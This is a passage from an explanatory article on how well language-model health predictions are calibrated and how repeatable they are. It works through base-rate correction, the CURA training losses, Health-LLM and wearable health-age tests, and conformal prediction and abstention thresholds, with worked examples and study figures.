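| 10% | 12,000 | 1,200 | 10% | 13,125 | 300 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 2,875 | 500 | 17.4% |

The model's AUROC is 0.73 at both hospitals. Both of its predicted risks are exactly right at the first hospital, but at the second it predicts 2,750 events and only 800 occur.

The numbers for the second hospital assume that the event looks the same at both hospitals, so that the same percentages of patients with and without it get the higher risk. At the first hospital, these were 62.5% of patients with the event (2,000 of 3,200) and 15.6% of those without it (2,000 of 12,800). The second hospital has 800 patients with the event and 15,200 without it, so 500 and 2,375 of them, respectively, would get the higher risk.

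A prediction of 50% is therefore four times as common among patients with the event as among the others. Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the odds of the event in the hospital, where odds are p / (1 − p). At the first hospital the result is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is a risk of 50%. At the second it is 4 × 0.053 = 0.21, which is a risk of 17.4%. To correct any predicted risk p, one needs only the old and new base rates:

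corrected odds = [p / (1 − p)] × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

If the share of patients with the outcome falls from 20% to 5%, the correction multiplies each patient's predicted odds by 0.21, so a predicted risk of 10% becomes 2.3%, 50% becomes 17.4% and 80% becomes 46%. The ranking of patients by risk stays the same. *Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* uses this correction to adapt a real model from a group in which 45.6% had significant cancer to one in which 24.5% did.

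The correction can change which patients are treated. Doctors who treat everyone with a risk of at least 20% accept up to four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. With the uncorrected model, the second hospital would treat 2,875 patients, 2,375 of them unnecessarily, which is nearly five unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. After the correction, no patient's predicted risk reaches 20%, so the hospital would treat nobody.

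The formula assumes that the hospitals differ only in how often the event occurs, so patients with the event must look the same at both, and so must patients without it. According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024), this assumption suits many diagnoses, because the disease causes the symptoms that the model uses. In many predictions of future events, the patient's characteristics cause the outcome instead. Suppose the second hospital has fewer deaths because its patients are younger. A model that uses age correctly already gives them lower risks, and the formula would lower those risks again. A hospital should therefore first compare the average predicted risk with its own event rate. In the example these are 17% and 5%, so the predictions need some correction, but if both were 5%, the formula would make the predictions too low.

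For a language model, the old base rate is usually unknown, because nobody trained the model on a set of patients with recorded outcomes. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) substitutes the model's average prediction. With MedJev's average of 31.2%, a new base rate of 2.6% would turn a predicted 50% into 5.6%. Iqbal and colleagues tested a version of this correction that also estimates the new base rate, applying it to Jev's predictions on five sets of non-medical texts. It lowered the ECE by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points on the two sets where Jev was worst calibrated, and made no clear difference on the other three. Recalibration with labelled cases helped far more, so a hospital that can look up what happened to its patients should use those outcomes to recalibrate.

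### Ensembles and multi-task predictions

Averaging the predictions of several models can also improve risk estimates. Chen, Li and colleagues tested this in *Uncertainty Quantification for Clinical Tasks with (Large) Language Models* (2024), using the records of 6,739 patients at Stanford to predict ten outcomes: a hospital stay of more than a week, transfer to intensive care, abnormal results on five blood tests, and new diagnoses of three conditions.

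The experiments with access to the model's internals used a model trained to predict the next medical code in a patient's record, much as other language models predict the next word. They added a small network on top of it for each outcome and trained that network to predict the outcome. The ensemble averaged the predictions of five such networks with different random starting values and settings. For eight of the outcomes, it lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.185 to 0.115. Running a single network several times, leaving out random parts each time, and averaging the results generally helped less.

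The far larger gains on the other two outcomes, low platelets and high potassium, are misleading because the single networks scored almost exactly as if they had given every patient a 50% risk. They had apparently learned nothing, so almost any working model would have beaten them. Multi-task training, in which one network predicts several related outcomes, lowered the ensemble's average ECE on the other eight outcomes only slightly further, to 0.106.

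Without access to the models' internals, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for each yes-or-no prediction five times and used the entropy of the answers to identify wrong ones. They tested 100 records per outcome. The average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.49 for either model alone and 0.65 for the pooled answers of both. As with diagnoses, adding a second model helps detect some errors that the first one repeats. Asking for several outcomes in one prompt barely changed the pooled average, at 0.64, but the AUROC for individual outcomes changed a lot, rising from 0.40 to 0.73 for high blood fats and falling from 0.85 to 0.59 for high potassium.

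The results for the blood tests are hard to interpret because, on four of the five, GPT-4's predictions had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.29, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The questions and the recorded outcomes may have used opposite labels, for example if one counted normal results as positive and the other counted abnormal ones. In that case the study also counted right answers as wrong when it tested the entropy.

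### CURA, which trains on errors and on similar patients

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, try to improve the risks during training. They start with a small language model for medical text, such as BioGPT, and train it on discharge summaries (the notes doctors write about a hospital stay) labelled with what happened to each patient. They then freeze the model and use it to convert every note into a list of numbers, so that similar notes get similar lists. Finally, 32 small networks each calculate a risk from the list, and the prediction p is their average. Training adjusts these networks to minimise

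L = L_base + L_ind + L_coh

L_base is the usual penalty for a prediction that doesn't match the outcome. If p is the predicted probability of the event, the penalty is −ln p for a patient who had the event and −ln(1 − p) for one who did not, with a different weight for each group.

L_ind concerns the individual patient:

L_ind = λ_ind × average of [−(1 − a) ln u − a ln(1 − u)]

Here a is the probability the model gave to what actually happened, and u is the entropy of p, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A predicted risk of 5% has u = 0.29. The expression in brackets is then 0.38 if the patient survives and 1.20 if the patient dies, so it heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions.

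L_coh compares the patient with similar ones:

L_coh = average of w × [−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

where q is the share of the 100 or 200 patients with the most similar notes who had the event. The weight w is λ_coh times the scaled entropy of q, so it is largest when about half of the similar patients had the event. If 40 of 200 similar patients died, the term pulls the prediction towards 20%. Together with L_base, it has the same effect as replacing the outcome y (1 or 0) with (y + wq) / (1 + w). Wang and colleagues set λ_coh to 0.01, so a survivor's label in this example moves only from 0 to 0.0014.

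The study tested CURA on five outcomes in MIMIC-IV, a database from one US academic hospital, using about 323,000 hospital stays for the two outcomes after discharge and 142,000 for the other three. The table gives Brier scores for BioGPT. The last column shows the score for giving every patient the average risk, which was calculated from the event rate and is not from the study.

| Outcome | Event rate | L_base only | CURA | Average risk for everyone |
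|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Intensive care for more than a day | 2.50% | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

CURA had a better Brier score than ordinary training on every outcome, and also beat an ensemble. For death within seven days, its AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.89. Most of the improvement for this outcome came from L_ind, which alone lowered the Brier score to 0.019. With two other language models, the Brier scores also improved, but the AUROC hardly changed.

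Predicting the average risk for every patient would have scored better than CURA on all five outcomes. CURA is still more useful for finding high-risk patients, because identical predictions can't rank patients, but a doctor shouldn't assume its risk estimates are accurate.

The weights in L_base are a likely cause. Developers commonly weight or duplicate rare events so that errors on them count more in training. This has the same effect as training on data from a hospital where the events are common. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested duplication and similar methods on data about ovarian tumours, about 20% of which were malignant. Raising the malignant share to 50% did not improve the AUROC, but it made the predicted odds of cancer about four times too high. The base-rate formula gives the same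 factor, since going from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by 4.

L_ind also has a flaw, because entropy measures uncertainty about the outcome, not about the risk. A correct risk of 20% has an entropy of u = 0.72, which L_ind penalises as too uncertain. With Wang and colleagues' setting of λ_ind = 0.5 and equal weights in L_base, a prediction of about 9% minimises the expected L_base + L_ind for a patient whose true risk is 20%. Extra weight on rare events raises predictions and L_ind lowers this patient's, so the final prediction depends on how far the two errors cancel.

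The researchers also measured false reassurance, the share of patients with the event whose predicted risk and uncertainty were both below 0.1. CURA had the lowest rate on four of the five outcomes. But u depends only on p, so a low-risk patient has an uncertainty below 0.1 only if p is below about 1.3%. When 0.88% of patients die, a well-calibrated model would put most patients below that level, including some who die. A model can therefore reduce false reassurance by overestimating everyone's risk.

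A doctor who writes a discharge summary already knows how long the patient stayed and whether they needed intensive care, so a model isn't really predicting these two outcomes. Deaths after discharge are a fairer test. For those, the most useful comparison would be with ordinary training followed by Platt scaling, which Wang and colleagues did not try. Platt scaling would correct much of the inflation and would need only patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows.

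## Predictions from wearable sensor data

Predictions from smartwatches and fitness bands are harder to check than hospital patients' predicted risks of death, which researchers can eventually compare with records of who died. The devices continuously record heart rate, steps and sleep, but much of what their owners want to know, such as how stressed they are or how well they are ageing, doesn't appear in any record.

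### How readings become a prompt

*Health-LLM* (Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2024) puts two weeks of readings into a prompt in two ways. The short version gives averages, for example 812 steps a day, 97 calories burned, a resting heart rate of 66.54, 487 minutes of sleep and a mood of 3 out of 5. The long version lists a value for each day, with "NaN" (not a number) where a reading is missing. Both versions end with a question, such as how ready the wearer is for exercise on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt can also give the wearer's age, sex and height, or explain what readiness means. That explanation improved predictions the most on average. Daily values helped some models, but not GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

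Averaging sensor data keeps the prompt short but can hide the event that matters. If someone's resting heart rate is 60 beats per minute for eleven days and 75 for three days during a fever, the two-week average is about 63, which looks normal.

Missing days can distort an average too. Suppose someone walks 8,000 steps on each of five days and doesn't wear the watch on the other two days of the week. Dividing the total by seven gives 5,714 steps a day, and dividing it by five gives 8,000. In a paper on estimating "health age", Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, divide by the number of days with valid data, so that time without the watch isn't counted as inactivity. They still had to drop 155 of 2,780 participants from one analysis because the data contained zeros where the last week's sleep was missing. In the *Health-LLM* example, 812 steps a day is very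 little, and the short prompt doesn't show whether the wearer was inactive or rarely wore the watch.

The same label can also cover different measurements. In the Google paper, the average resting heart rate was 68 in one group and 55 in another, where the researchers substituted each day's lowest heart rate. The groups contained different people, but the difference in definition probably explains much of the gap. A language model that receives only "resting heart rate: 55" can't correct for this difference in definition.

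### The arithmetic and the target

Even if every reading is right, the model may calculate badly. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *WearableQA*, using the records of 200 real users. Each record has blood test results and up to 500 days of readings for 16 daily measures, or as many as 8,000 readings. Some of the 4,084 questions are about values that can be computed from the readings, such as a trend or the time a signal took to recover. Others are about what a pattern means for the person's health. A program computed the correct answers from the data. Each question has ten options, so guessing would give 10% accuracy.

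The 14 models scored between 19.6% and 72.9%, most of them below 60%. They did especially poorly on questions that required deriving the answer from the raw measurements. The stronger models also did clearly worse on questions that combined two or more signals than on questions about one.

A model that can run code should avoid most arithmetic mistakes, but the labels it has to predict can still be uncertain. In one of the datasets used in *Health-LLM*, participants rated their own stress, fatigue and readiness in a phone app. Two people in the same physical state may choose different numbers, and one person may choose different numbers on two similar days. Their self-rated mood is also part of the prompt, so the model partly predicts one self-rating from another.

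### Health-LLM and its baselines

Kim and colleagues tested twelve models on ten tasks from four datasets. The models predicted stress, readiness, fatigue and sleep quality from the first dataset, which covered 16 people who wore a Fitbit for five months. They predicted sleep disorders and resilience to stress from the second, which covered 71 people, and anxiety and depression scores from the third, which covered 497. The fourth dataset came from a laboratory where 49 people exercised while wearing several devices, and the models had to name the activity and estimate the calories burned.

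For seven of the tasks, the researchers measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the prediction and the recorded value:

MAE = (1/N) Σ_i |prediction_i − recorded value_i|

For the other three, they counted correct answers. The table shows six of the ten tasks. The researchers gave GPT-4 three solved examples, had it reason through each case five times, and combined the five answers, a method called self-consistency. HealthAlpaca is a 13-billion-parameter model that they trained on these tasks. The last column gives the better result from two conventional methods, a support vector machine and a random forest, which also learned from each task's data.

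| Task | Measure | GPT-4, five paths | HealthAlpaca | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Mean error | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Readiness (0–10) | Mean error | 0.86 | 1.08 | 1.45 |
| Sleep quality | Mean error | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Calories burned | Mean error | 31.1 | 28.5 | 25.4 |
| Fatigue | Accuracy | 46.0% | 61.2% | 61.8% |
| Type of activity | Accuracy | 22.5% | 51.0% | 32.3% |

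GPT-4 clearly outperformed the conventional methods on stress and readiness, roughly matched them on sleep quality, and did worse on the other three. Using five paths instead of one did not reliably improve the predictions. It reduced GPT-4's error for readiness from 1.84 to 0.86, but it also lowered accuracy on fatigue from 73.9% to 46.0% for GPT-4 and from 77.0% to 43.3% for GPT-3.5.

The two conventional methods used as baselines were right only 9% and 10% of the time on the yes-or-no question of whether someone had a sleep disorder. Reversing all their answers would have made them right about 90% of the time, so the study may have swapped the labels. The language models' lead on that task is therefore weak evidence that they predict better.

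Training on one dataset also didn't carry over well to others. A smaller medical model, MedAlpaca, predicted readiness with an error of 2.18 without any training on wearable data. Training it on the dataset that includes readiness cut the error to 0.94, but training it on the sleep and resilience data raised the error to 3.26.

Kim and colleagues also read some of the models' explanations. Gemini-Pro made a reasonable prediction of readiness but wrongly described the wearer's average calorie burn as within the recommended daily range. A mean error can't reveal this fault, because the predicted number was acceptable. GPT-3.5 misread the part of the question about resting heart rate. Given the same sleep record, HealthAlpaca found no disorder in the overall figures, while GPT-4 pointed to inconsistencies and poor sleep efficiency.

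### What later tests changed

These models are all long out of date, but later work raises a more basic doubt about the scores. *HealthSLM-Bench* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on eight of the ten tasks. Without examples in the prompt, their average error for stress was 0.61, compared with 0.64 for the larger models in *Health-LLM*. With five examples, five of the seven small models that gave valid answers had an error of 0.40 or 0.41.

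Such similar results from different models suggest that they gave nearly everyone the same answer. Suppose 60% of people rate their stress as 3 out of 5, 20% as 2 and 20% as 4. A program that always outputs 3 then has a mean error of 0.40 without using any sensor data. Wang and colleagues report that answers varied little on stress, fatigue and sleep quality when the prompt contained five examples or fewer, probably because so few examples covered only some of the possible ratings. A mean error for a self-rated scale should therefore always appear next to the error of the best constant answer.

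Newer models and tools have not settled the matter. *OpenMHC* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 32 health outcomes. The models received weekly statistics as text or a week's readings as a coloured chart, and one version was an agent that could use tools and look up three similar cases. The agent had the worst overall score and the worst average rank in the comparison, so better arithmetic is evidently not enough. (It ran on the older of the two models.)

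The wording of the data also matters. *It's All in the Way You Say It* (2026) compared several ways of describing the same physiological data when predicting glucose problems after a meal. Conventional trained models predicted high glucose best at all three time horizons. On another task, the best prompted language model outperformed them at all three, even without examples. Both results compare the highest test score from each group of methods, which favours whichever group had more attempts.

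### How the ICC measures repeatability

A health age expresses a person's health as an age, so a 50-year-old in good shape might have a health age of 47. This score has no true value to check it against, so researchers test whether repeated runs on the same data agree. They often report this test-retest reliability as an intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares differences between people with differences between repeated runs.

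Suppose a model estimates the health ages of two groups of three people, three times each:

| Group | Person | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anna | 33 | 35 | 37 | 35 |
| A | Ben | 50 | 52 | 48 | 50 |
| A | Carla | 67 | 63 | 65 | 65 |
| B | Dan | 46 | 48 | 50 | 48 |
| B | Eva | 50 | 52 | 48 | 50 |
| B | Filip | 54 | 50 | 52 | 52 |

Each person's three estimates have a standard deviation of 2 years. In group A that hardly matters, because every run puts Anna first and Carla last. In group B, run 2 makes Dan the youngest and Eva the oldest, and run 3 makes Eva the youngest. The version of the ICC for a single run is

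ICC = (M_people − M_error) / (M_people + (k − 1) × M_error)

Here k is the number of runs, M_people is k times the variance of the people's averages, and M_error is the variation that remains after removing each person's average and each run's average. M_error is 6 in both groups. M_people is 3 × 225 = 675 in group A and 3 × 4 = 12 in group B, so the ICC is 669/687 = 0.97 in group A and 6/24 = 0.25 in group B. A reader therefore needs both the ICC, which shows how well estimates from one run distinguish people, and the standard deviation, which shows how many years a person's estimate varies between runs.

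### The health-age test

The Google researchers ran this test on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In one version, the model received raw signals over several days, including blood oxygen, a sleep score, active minutes, sleep duration, steps and heart rate variability (how much the time between beats changes). In the other, it received only the curated measures from the researchers' own formula for health age. They asked for a single whole number, switched off caching so the server couldn't return a stored answer, and ran the model three times per participant at each of three temperatures. When the model gave a range such as 45–48, they used the midpoint.

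| Input | Temperature | Average SD between runs (years) | ICC, one run | ICC, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signals | 0.1 | 1.35 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Raw signals | 0.5 | 2.06 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Raw signals | 1.0 | 3.37 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Curated measures | 0.1 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Curated measures | 0.5 | 3.54 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Curated measures | 1.0 | 3.20 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

With raw signals, repeatability fell steadily as the sampling temperature rose, but with curated measures it collapsed once the temperature reached 0.5. The estimates from curated measures also differed systematically between every pair of temperatures, while those from raw signals showed a barely significant overall difference and no significant difference between any pair.

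With a standard deviation of 3.37 years, the model's age estimates from two runs on the same data differ by almost 4 years on average. In the study's formula, perfect scores on all four main measures lower a person's estimated age by at most 3.3 years. Someone who asked the model for an estimate before and after three months of exercise couldn't tell whether a change came from the exercise or from the variation between runs.

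The ICCs are lower than one would expect from these standard deviations. The participants' actual ages had a standard deviation of 12 years. If the estimates had varied that much between people, a run-to-run spread of 3.37 years would still have given an ICC of about 0.93. An ICC of 0.20 implies that the standard deviation of the estimates between people was only about 1.7 years. Perhaps the model didn't know the participants' ages, or the estimates for a few people were very unstable, which would lower the ICC more than it would raise the average standard deviation.

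Lee and colleagues also compared the estimates with two established scores. One is Life's Essential 8, the American Heart Association's measure of heart health, with the diet questions left out. The other rates the severity of metabolic syndrome, a combination of excess weight, high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats and sugar. They subtracted each person's actual age from the estimate and correlated the difference with the scores. For heart health, the correlation was about −0.11 with raw signals and −0.19 to −0.21 with curated measures, negative because a higher score means better health. For metabolic syndrome, it was 0.05 to 0.06 with raw signals and 0.10 to 0.12 with curated measures.

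A correlation of −0.21 accounts for less than 5% of the variation between people. Run-to-run noise weakens a correlation, but not enough to explain a value this low. Even if each estimate came from a single run with an ICC of 0.54, removing all the noise would only strengthen the correlation to about −0.29. Averaging more runs would therefore make the estimates more stable, but they would still be only weakly related to heart health. At low temperature, estimates from the raw signals also varied less between runs than those from the curated measures, but they correlated less with health.

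### A fixed formula instead

The researchers chose to calculate health age with a formula:

health age = actual age + (1 / 0.1) × Σ_i w_i ln(h_i)

For each measure i, h_i is a hazard ratio from published studies, which compares the rate of disease at the person's level with the rate at a reference level. The weights w_i prevent double counting, since people who take many steps also tend to have many active minutes. The 0.1 reflects the assumption that the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age.

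Take a 50-year-old who has a resting heart rate of 70, walks 7,000 steps a day, sleeps five hours and gets 100 active minutes a week:

| Measure | Hazard ratio | Weight | Years added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate of 70 | 1.08 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 7,000 steps (reference 8,000) | 1.14 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 5 hours of sleep (reference 6 to 9) | 1.20 | 0.88 | 1.60 |
| 100 active minutes (reference below 115) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 |

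The health age is 52.8, and the same inputs will always give 52.8. The user can also see that short sleep is the largest contributor.

The formula's correlation with the heart-health score had an absolute value of 0.51, partly because both use sleep duration and active minutes. The comparison with the language model also seems uneven, because the formula's correlation appears to use the full health age, which includes actual age, while the researchers subtracted actual age from the model's estimates.

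A better test is whether the formula predicts disease. Among 14,663 people without diabetes, high blood pressure or cardiovascular disease, using age, sex and body mass index to rank who would develop one of these conditions sooner gave a score of 0.649, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Adding the difference between health age and actual age raised the score to 0.654. This gain is statistically significant but very small, so the formula's main advantages over the model are that it is repeatable and anyone can inspect it. But it will process a faulty reading without warning unless a range check stops the reading first.

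### One heart, graded from F to B

In January 2026, a columnist ran a less formal version of the same test, described in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*. He gave ChatGPT Health 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements and asked for a simple score for heart health and longevity. He got an F, then a D after he added his medical records. When he repeated the question, the grades ranged from F to B. Anthropic's Claude gave him grades from C to B−.

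His doctor disagreed with the F and considered his risk of a heart attack so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the analysis "baseless" and the variation "totally unacceptable", because it could frighten healthy people and reassure sick ones. OpenAI said that it couldn't reproduce such wide swings and that ChatGPT might weigh the connected data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next. It said it was working to make the answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said that some variation is inherent in chatbots.

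OpenAI's explanation suggests a source of variation that the Google test excluded by using identical input on every run. A product with access to ten years of data has to select what goes into each prompt, and the selection can change. Some of ChatGPT's answers did not use the columnist's recent blood tests, and in some conversations it lost track of his age and sex.

The sensor data also had problems. Much of the bad grade was based on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Measuring VO2 max properly requires a treadmill and a mask, and independent researchers have found that the watch's estimates are 13% too low on average. His resting heart rate also jumped whenever he bought a new watch, which suggests that the device had changed rather than his heart. Asking him about the jumps could have explained them.

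An ICC can't be calculated from one person's data because there are no differences between people to compare with. The article also doesn't give the number of times each grade came up. The test shows that such swings happened, but not how common they were among users, and the columnist was using an early version of the product.

### A heart rate for every segment

A model that always gives an answer can also hide when the signal was too poor to use. *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) describes a wristband for people in low- and middle-income countries, built from parts costing $12.72. It shines light into the skin and records the pulse in four-second bursts. Cheap sensors and wrist movement make these signals noisy. A conventional program looks for the peaks of the pulse wave and gives no result when the signal fails its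 quality checks. The wristband system instead sends the raw numbers to GPT-4o-mini with a prompt that asks for the heart rate and blood oxygen "you think it represents" and allows the answer "N/A" for invalid data.

They compared the two methods on 1,003 recordings from 22 healthy people, reduced to the wristband's sampling rate:

| | Conventional program | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Segments with a result | 70.29% | 100% |
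| Mean error, heart rate (beats per minute) | 22.49 | 11.96 |
| Mean error, blood oxygen (percentage points) | 2.30 | 1.39 |
| Accuracy for sitting, walking or running | 32.80% | 38.48% |

The conventional program's average errors cover only the roughly 705 segments for which it gave a result, while the model's cover all 1,003. The model still had lower average errors on the shared segments. Its heart-rate errors total 1,003 × 11.96 = 11,996 beats. Even if all of that error fell on the 705 shared segments, the average there would be 17.0, below the program's 22.49. The same calculation for blood oxygen gives an average of at most 1.98, below the program's 2.30.

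However, based on these figures, the model's average error could be anywhere from 0 to 40 beats per minute on the other 298 segments, which only the model gave an estimate for. Ahsan and colleagues had reference values for every segment, so they could have reported this error separately. It is the most important number for deciding whether to fill the gaps.

This program is also easy to beat. An average error of 22 beats per minute is large even for a four-second burst, where miscounting by one beat changes the result by 15 beats per minute. Blood oxygen varies so little among healthy people that always answering 97.5% would seldom be wrong by more than 2.5 points and might match the model's error of 1.39. Guessing among three activities would be right about 33% of the time, so neither method recognised them much better than chance. The model also ran at a temperature of 1.3, higher than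 any setting in the Google test, and the researchers did not report whether it gives the same heart rate when shown the same burst twice.

Ahsan and colleagues openly call their method "coverage-first", meaning that it puts a continuous record ahead of accuracy, and they present the wristband as a wellness aid, not a diagnostic tool. But when 20 students wore it for four days, their average trust in AI rose from 3.25 to 3.80 out of 5, although nobody checked the readings against a reference device during those days. A wearer who sees a gap in the record knows to adjust the band and measure again, but has no reason to do so if a plausible value such as 72 fills the gap.

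## Withholding answers and setting error limits

A system that answers clinical questions can withhold an answer and refer the case to a person, just as a wristband can leave a gap in its record. But referral takes a clinician's time, and if nobody follows it up, the patient may be worse off than with an imperfect answer. The confidence a system needs before it answers should therefore depend on the harm a mistake would cause and on the time and risk a referral would involve.

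### A threshold from two costs

Let H be the harm of a wrong answer and R the cost of a referral, in the same units. If an answer is right with probability q, giving it has an expected harm of (1 − q) × H. Answering is the better choice when

(1 − q) × H < R, which means q > 1 − R/H

If a wrong diagnosis for the breathless woman would be 20 times as bad as asking a senior doctor to review her case, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 95%. The model's confidence is only 90%, so the software should refer her. If a wrong diagnosis were only five times as bad, the threshold would be 80% and the software would answer. The enoxaparin dose needs its own threshold because a wrong dose does a different amount of harm.

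The senior doctor can also be wrong. If the probability of this is e, the expected loss from a referral is R + eH, and the threshold falls to 1 − e − R/H. With e = 10% and H = 20R, the threshold is 85%, compared with 95% if the doctor is never wrong.

The formula gives bad decisions if the confidence is poorly calibrated. If only 70 of 100 patients like this woman have a clot, then with H = 5R the expected harm of answering is 0.3 × 5R = 1.5R, so the software should refer her even though 90% is above the threshold. The same problem occurs with the 100 invented answers used earlier to explain scoring. With H = 6R the threshold is 83%, so the system would answer the 50 cases with 90% confidence and refer the other 50. Ten of its answers would be wrong, so the total harm would be 10 × 6R + 50R = 110R, compared with 100R for referring everyone.

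Few hospitals could put a number on H. They may find it easier to set an error limit, such as that the right diagnosis is missing in at most 10% of cases, and then use cases with known answers to find the threshold that meets it.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction does this by returning a set of candidate answers instead of one. Let a be the share of cases in which the set may miss the correct answer. The most common version has four steps:

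1. Collect n cases with known answers that the model has not trained on.
2. Give each case the score 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.
4. For a new case, keep every candidate answer whose own 1 − p is no higher than that score.

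With n = 99 and a = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th score is 0.75, the system keeps every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 25%. For the breathless woman, the model gave 60% to pulmonary embolism, 30% to pneumonia and 10% to heart failure, so the set contains embolism and pneumonia. This set is more useful to the doctor than "embolism, 60%" because it includes the alternative that the next test has to rule out.

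The method works because of a simple fact about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case step 4 keeps the correct answer. In general,

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − a

This probability is called the coverage. The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, so the scores can come from token probabilities, stated confidence or agreement among repeated answers. A poor score makes the sets larger but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

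A stricter error limit a requires more checked cases. With eight cases and a = 0.1, the rank is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There are only eight scores, so the system has to keep every candidate. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 checked cases.

### An average over cases

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. The exact condition, called exchangeability, is that the old and new cases were equally likely to have come in any order.

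Even when this holds, the 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of checked cases and over patients. A hospital has only one set of checked cases. With 99 cases, the coverage it actually gets has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so 85% would not be unusual. Coverage can also differ between groups of patients. If it is 95% for nine-tenths of patients and 45% for the rest, the overall figure is still 90%. The woman's set of possible diagnoses either contains the right one or doesn't, and if patients with poor kidney function are the group with 45% coverage, the doctor can't tell that from the guarantee.

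A set can also meet the coverage target and be almost useless because it contains most of the options. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two open models with 7 billion parameters on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. But at 90% coverage, the sets from the better model, Qwen2.5-7B, contained on average 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic, and those from Jais contained 86% and 89%. Picking 90% of the options at random would give the same coverage.

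Withholding answers worked better on the same data. Qwen2.5-7B got 43.9% of all the English questions wrong, but only 9.8% of the fifth it was most confident about.

### Limiting errors among the answers given

The 90% guarantee applies to all conformal sets taken together, so a doctor who accepts an answer whenever the set contains only one diagnosis may be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose 300 of 1,000 sets contain a single diagnosis. The guarantee allows about 100 of the 1,000 to omit the correct diagnosis. Large sets seldom omit it, so most of those 100 could be among the 300. If all of them were, a third of the single answers would be wrong.

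To limit errors among the answers given, one has to choose a threshold for that purpose. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, go through a list of candidate thresholds. For each one, they count the checked cases that the system would answer (m) and the errors among them (f), and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. The simpler of their two formulas is

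upper limit = f/m + √(ln(1/γ) / 2m)

where γ is the accepted chance that the true rate is higher. They then use the threshold that answers the most cases while keeping the upper limit within the target.

Suppose 200 checked cases pass a threshold and 10 of them (5%) are errors. With γ = 0.05, the formula gives an upper limit of 13.7%. Dong and Shinnou's other formula, based on the exact binomial distribution, gives about 8.4%. A hospital with a 10% target could therefore use this threshold under the exact formula but not under the simple one. With no errors, the exact formula gives roughly the 3/n from the earlier section on safety claims.

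Testing many thresholds raises the chance that one looks good by luck. The proof therefore divides γ by the number of thresholds and requires that the list be fixed before anyone sees which answers were wrong. Dong and Shinnou's published algorithm leaves out both precautions, so a programmer who copied it would not get the guarantee.

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested this safety margin on five open models that answer questions about medical images, using nine kinds of confidence score. When the threshold was chosen without the margin, so that the error rate on the checked questions was just within 20%, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 tests. With the margin, it exceeded 20% in one of 210 tests.

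The margin requires many labelled questions. When the researchers set one threshold for all five models together, 250 or fewer labelled questions were never enough to guarantee a 20% error limit. They could not guarantee a 5% limit in any of 462 attempts, even with up to 2,500 questions. They tried 100 candidate thresholds at a time, and under the exact formula each would need about 150 answered questions with no errors to support a 5% limit. The models, which were wrong 28% to 69% of the time, never answered that many without an error.

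A hospital can also use some of its checked cases to improve the confidence score. On SLAKE, a set of radiology questions, with 1,000 checked questions and a 20% error limit, the five models together could answer 6.8% of questions using a score trained on everyday photographs. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues used half of the 1,000 to retrain the score on medical images and the other half to set the threshold, the answer rate rose to 37.6%. But with 500 checked questions, retraining cut the answer rate of one model, whose original score was already good, from 48.7% to 5.1%, because too few questions remained to set the threshold. Whether retraining helps depends on the model and the number of checked cases, so a hospital would have to test the score with and without it.

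### Drug labels and radiology reports

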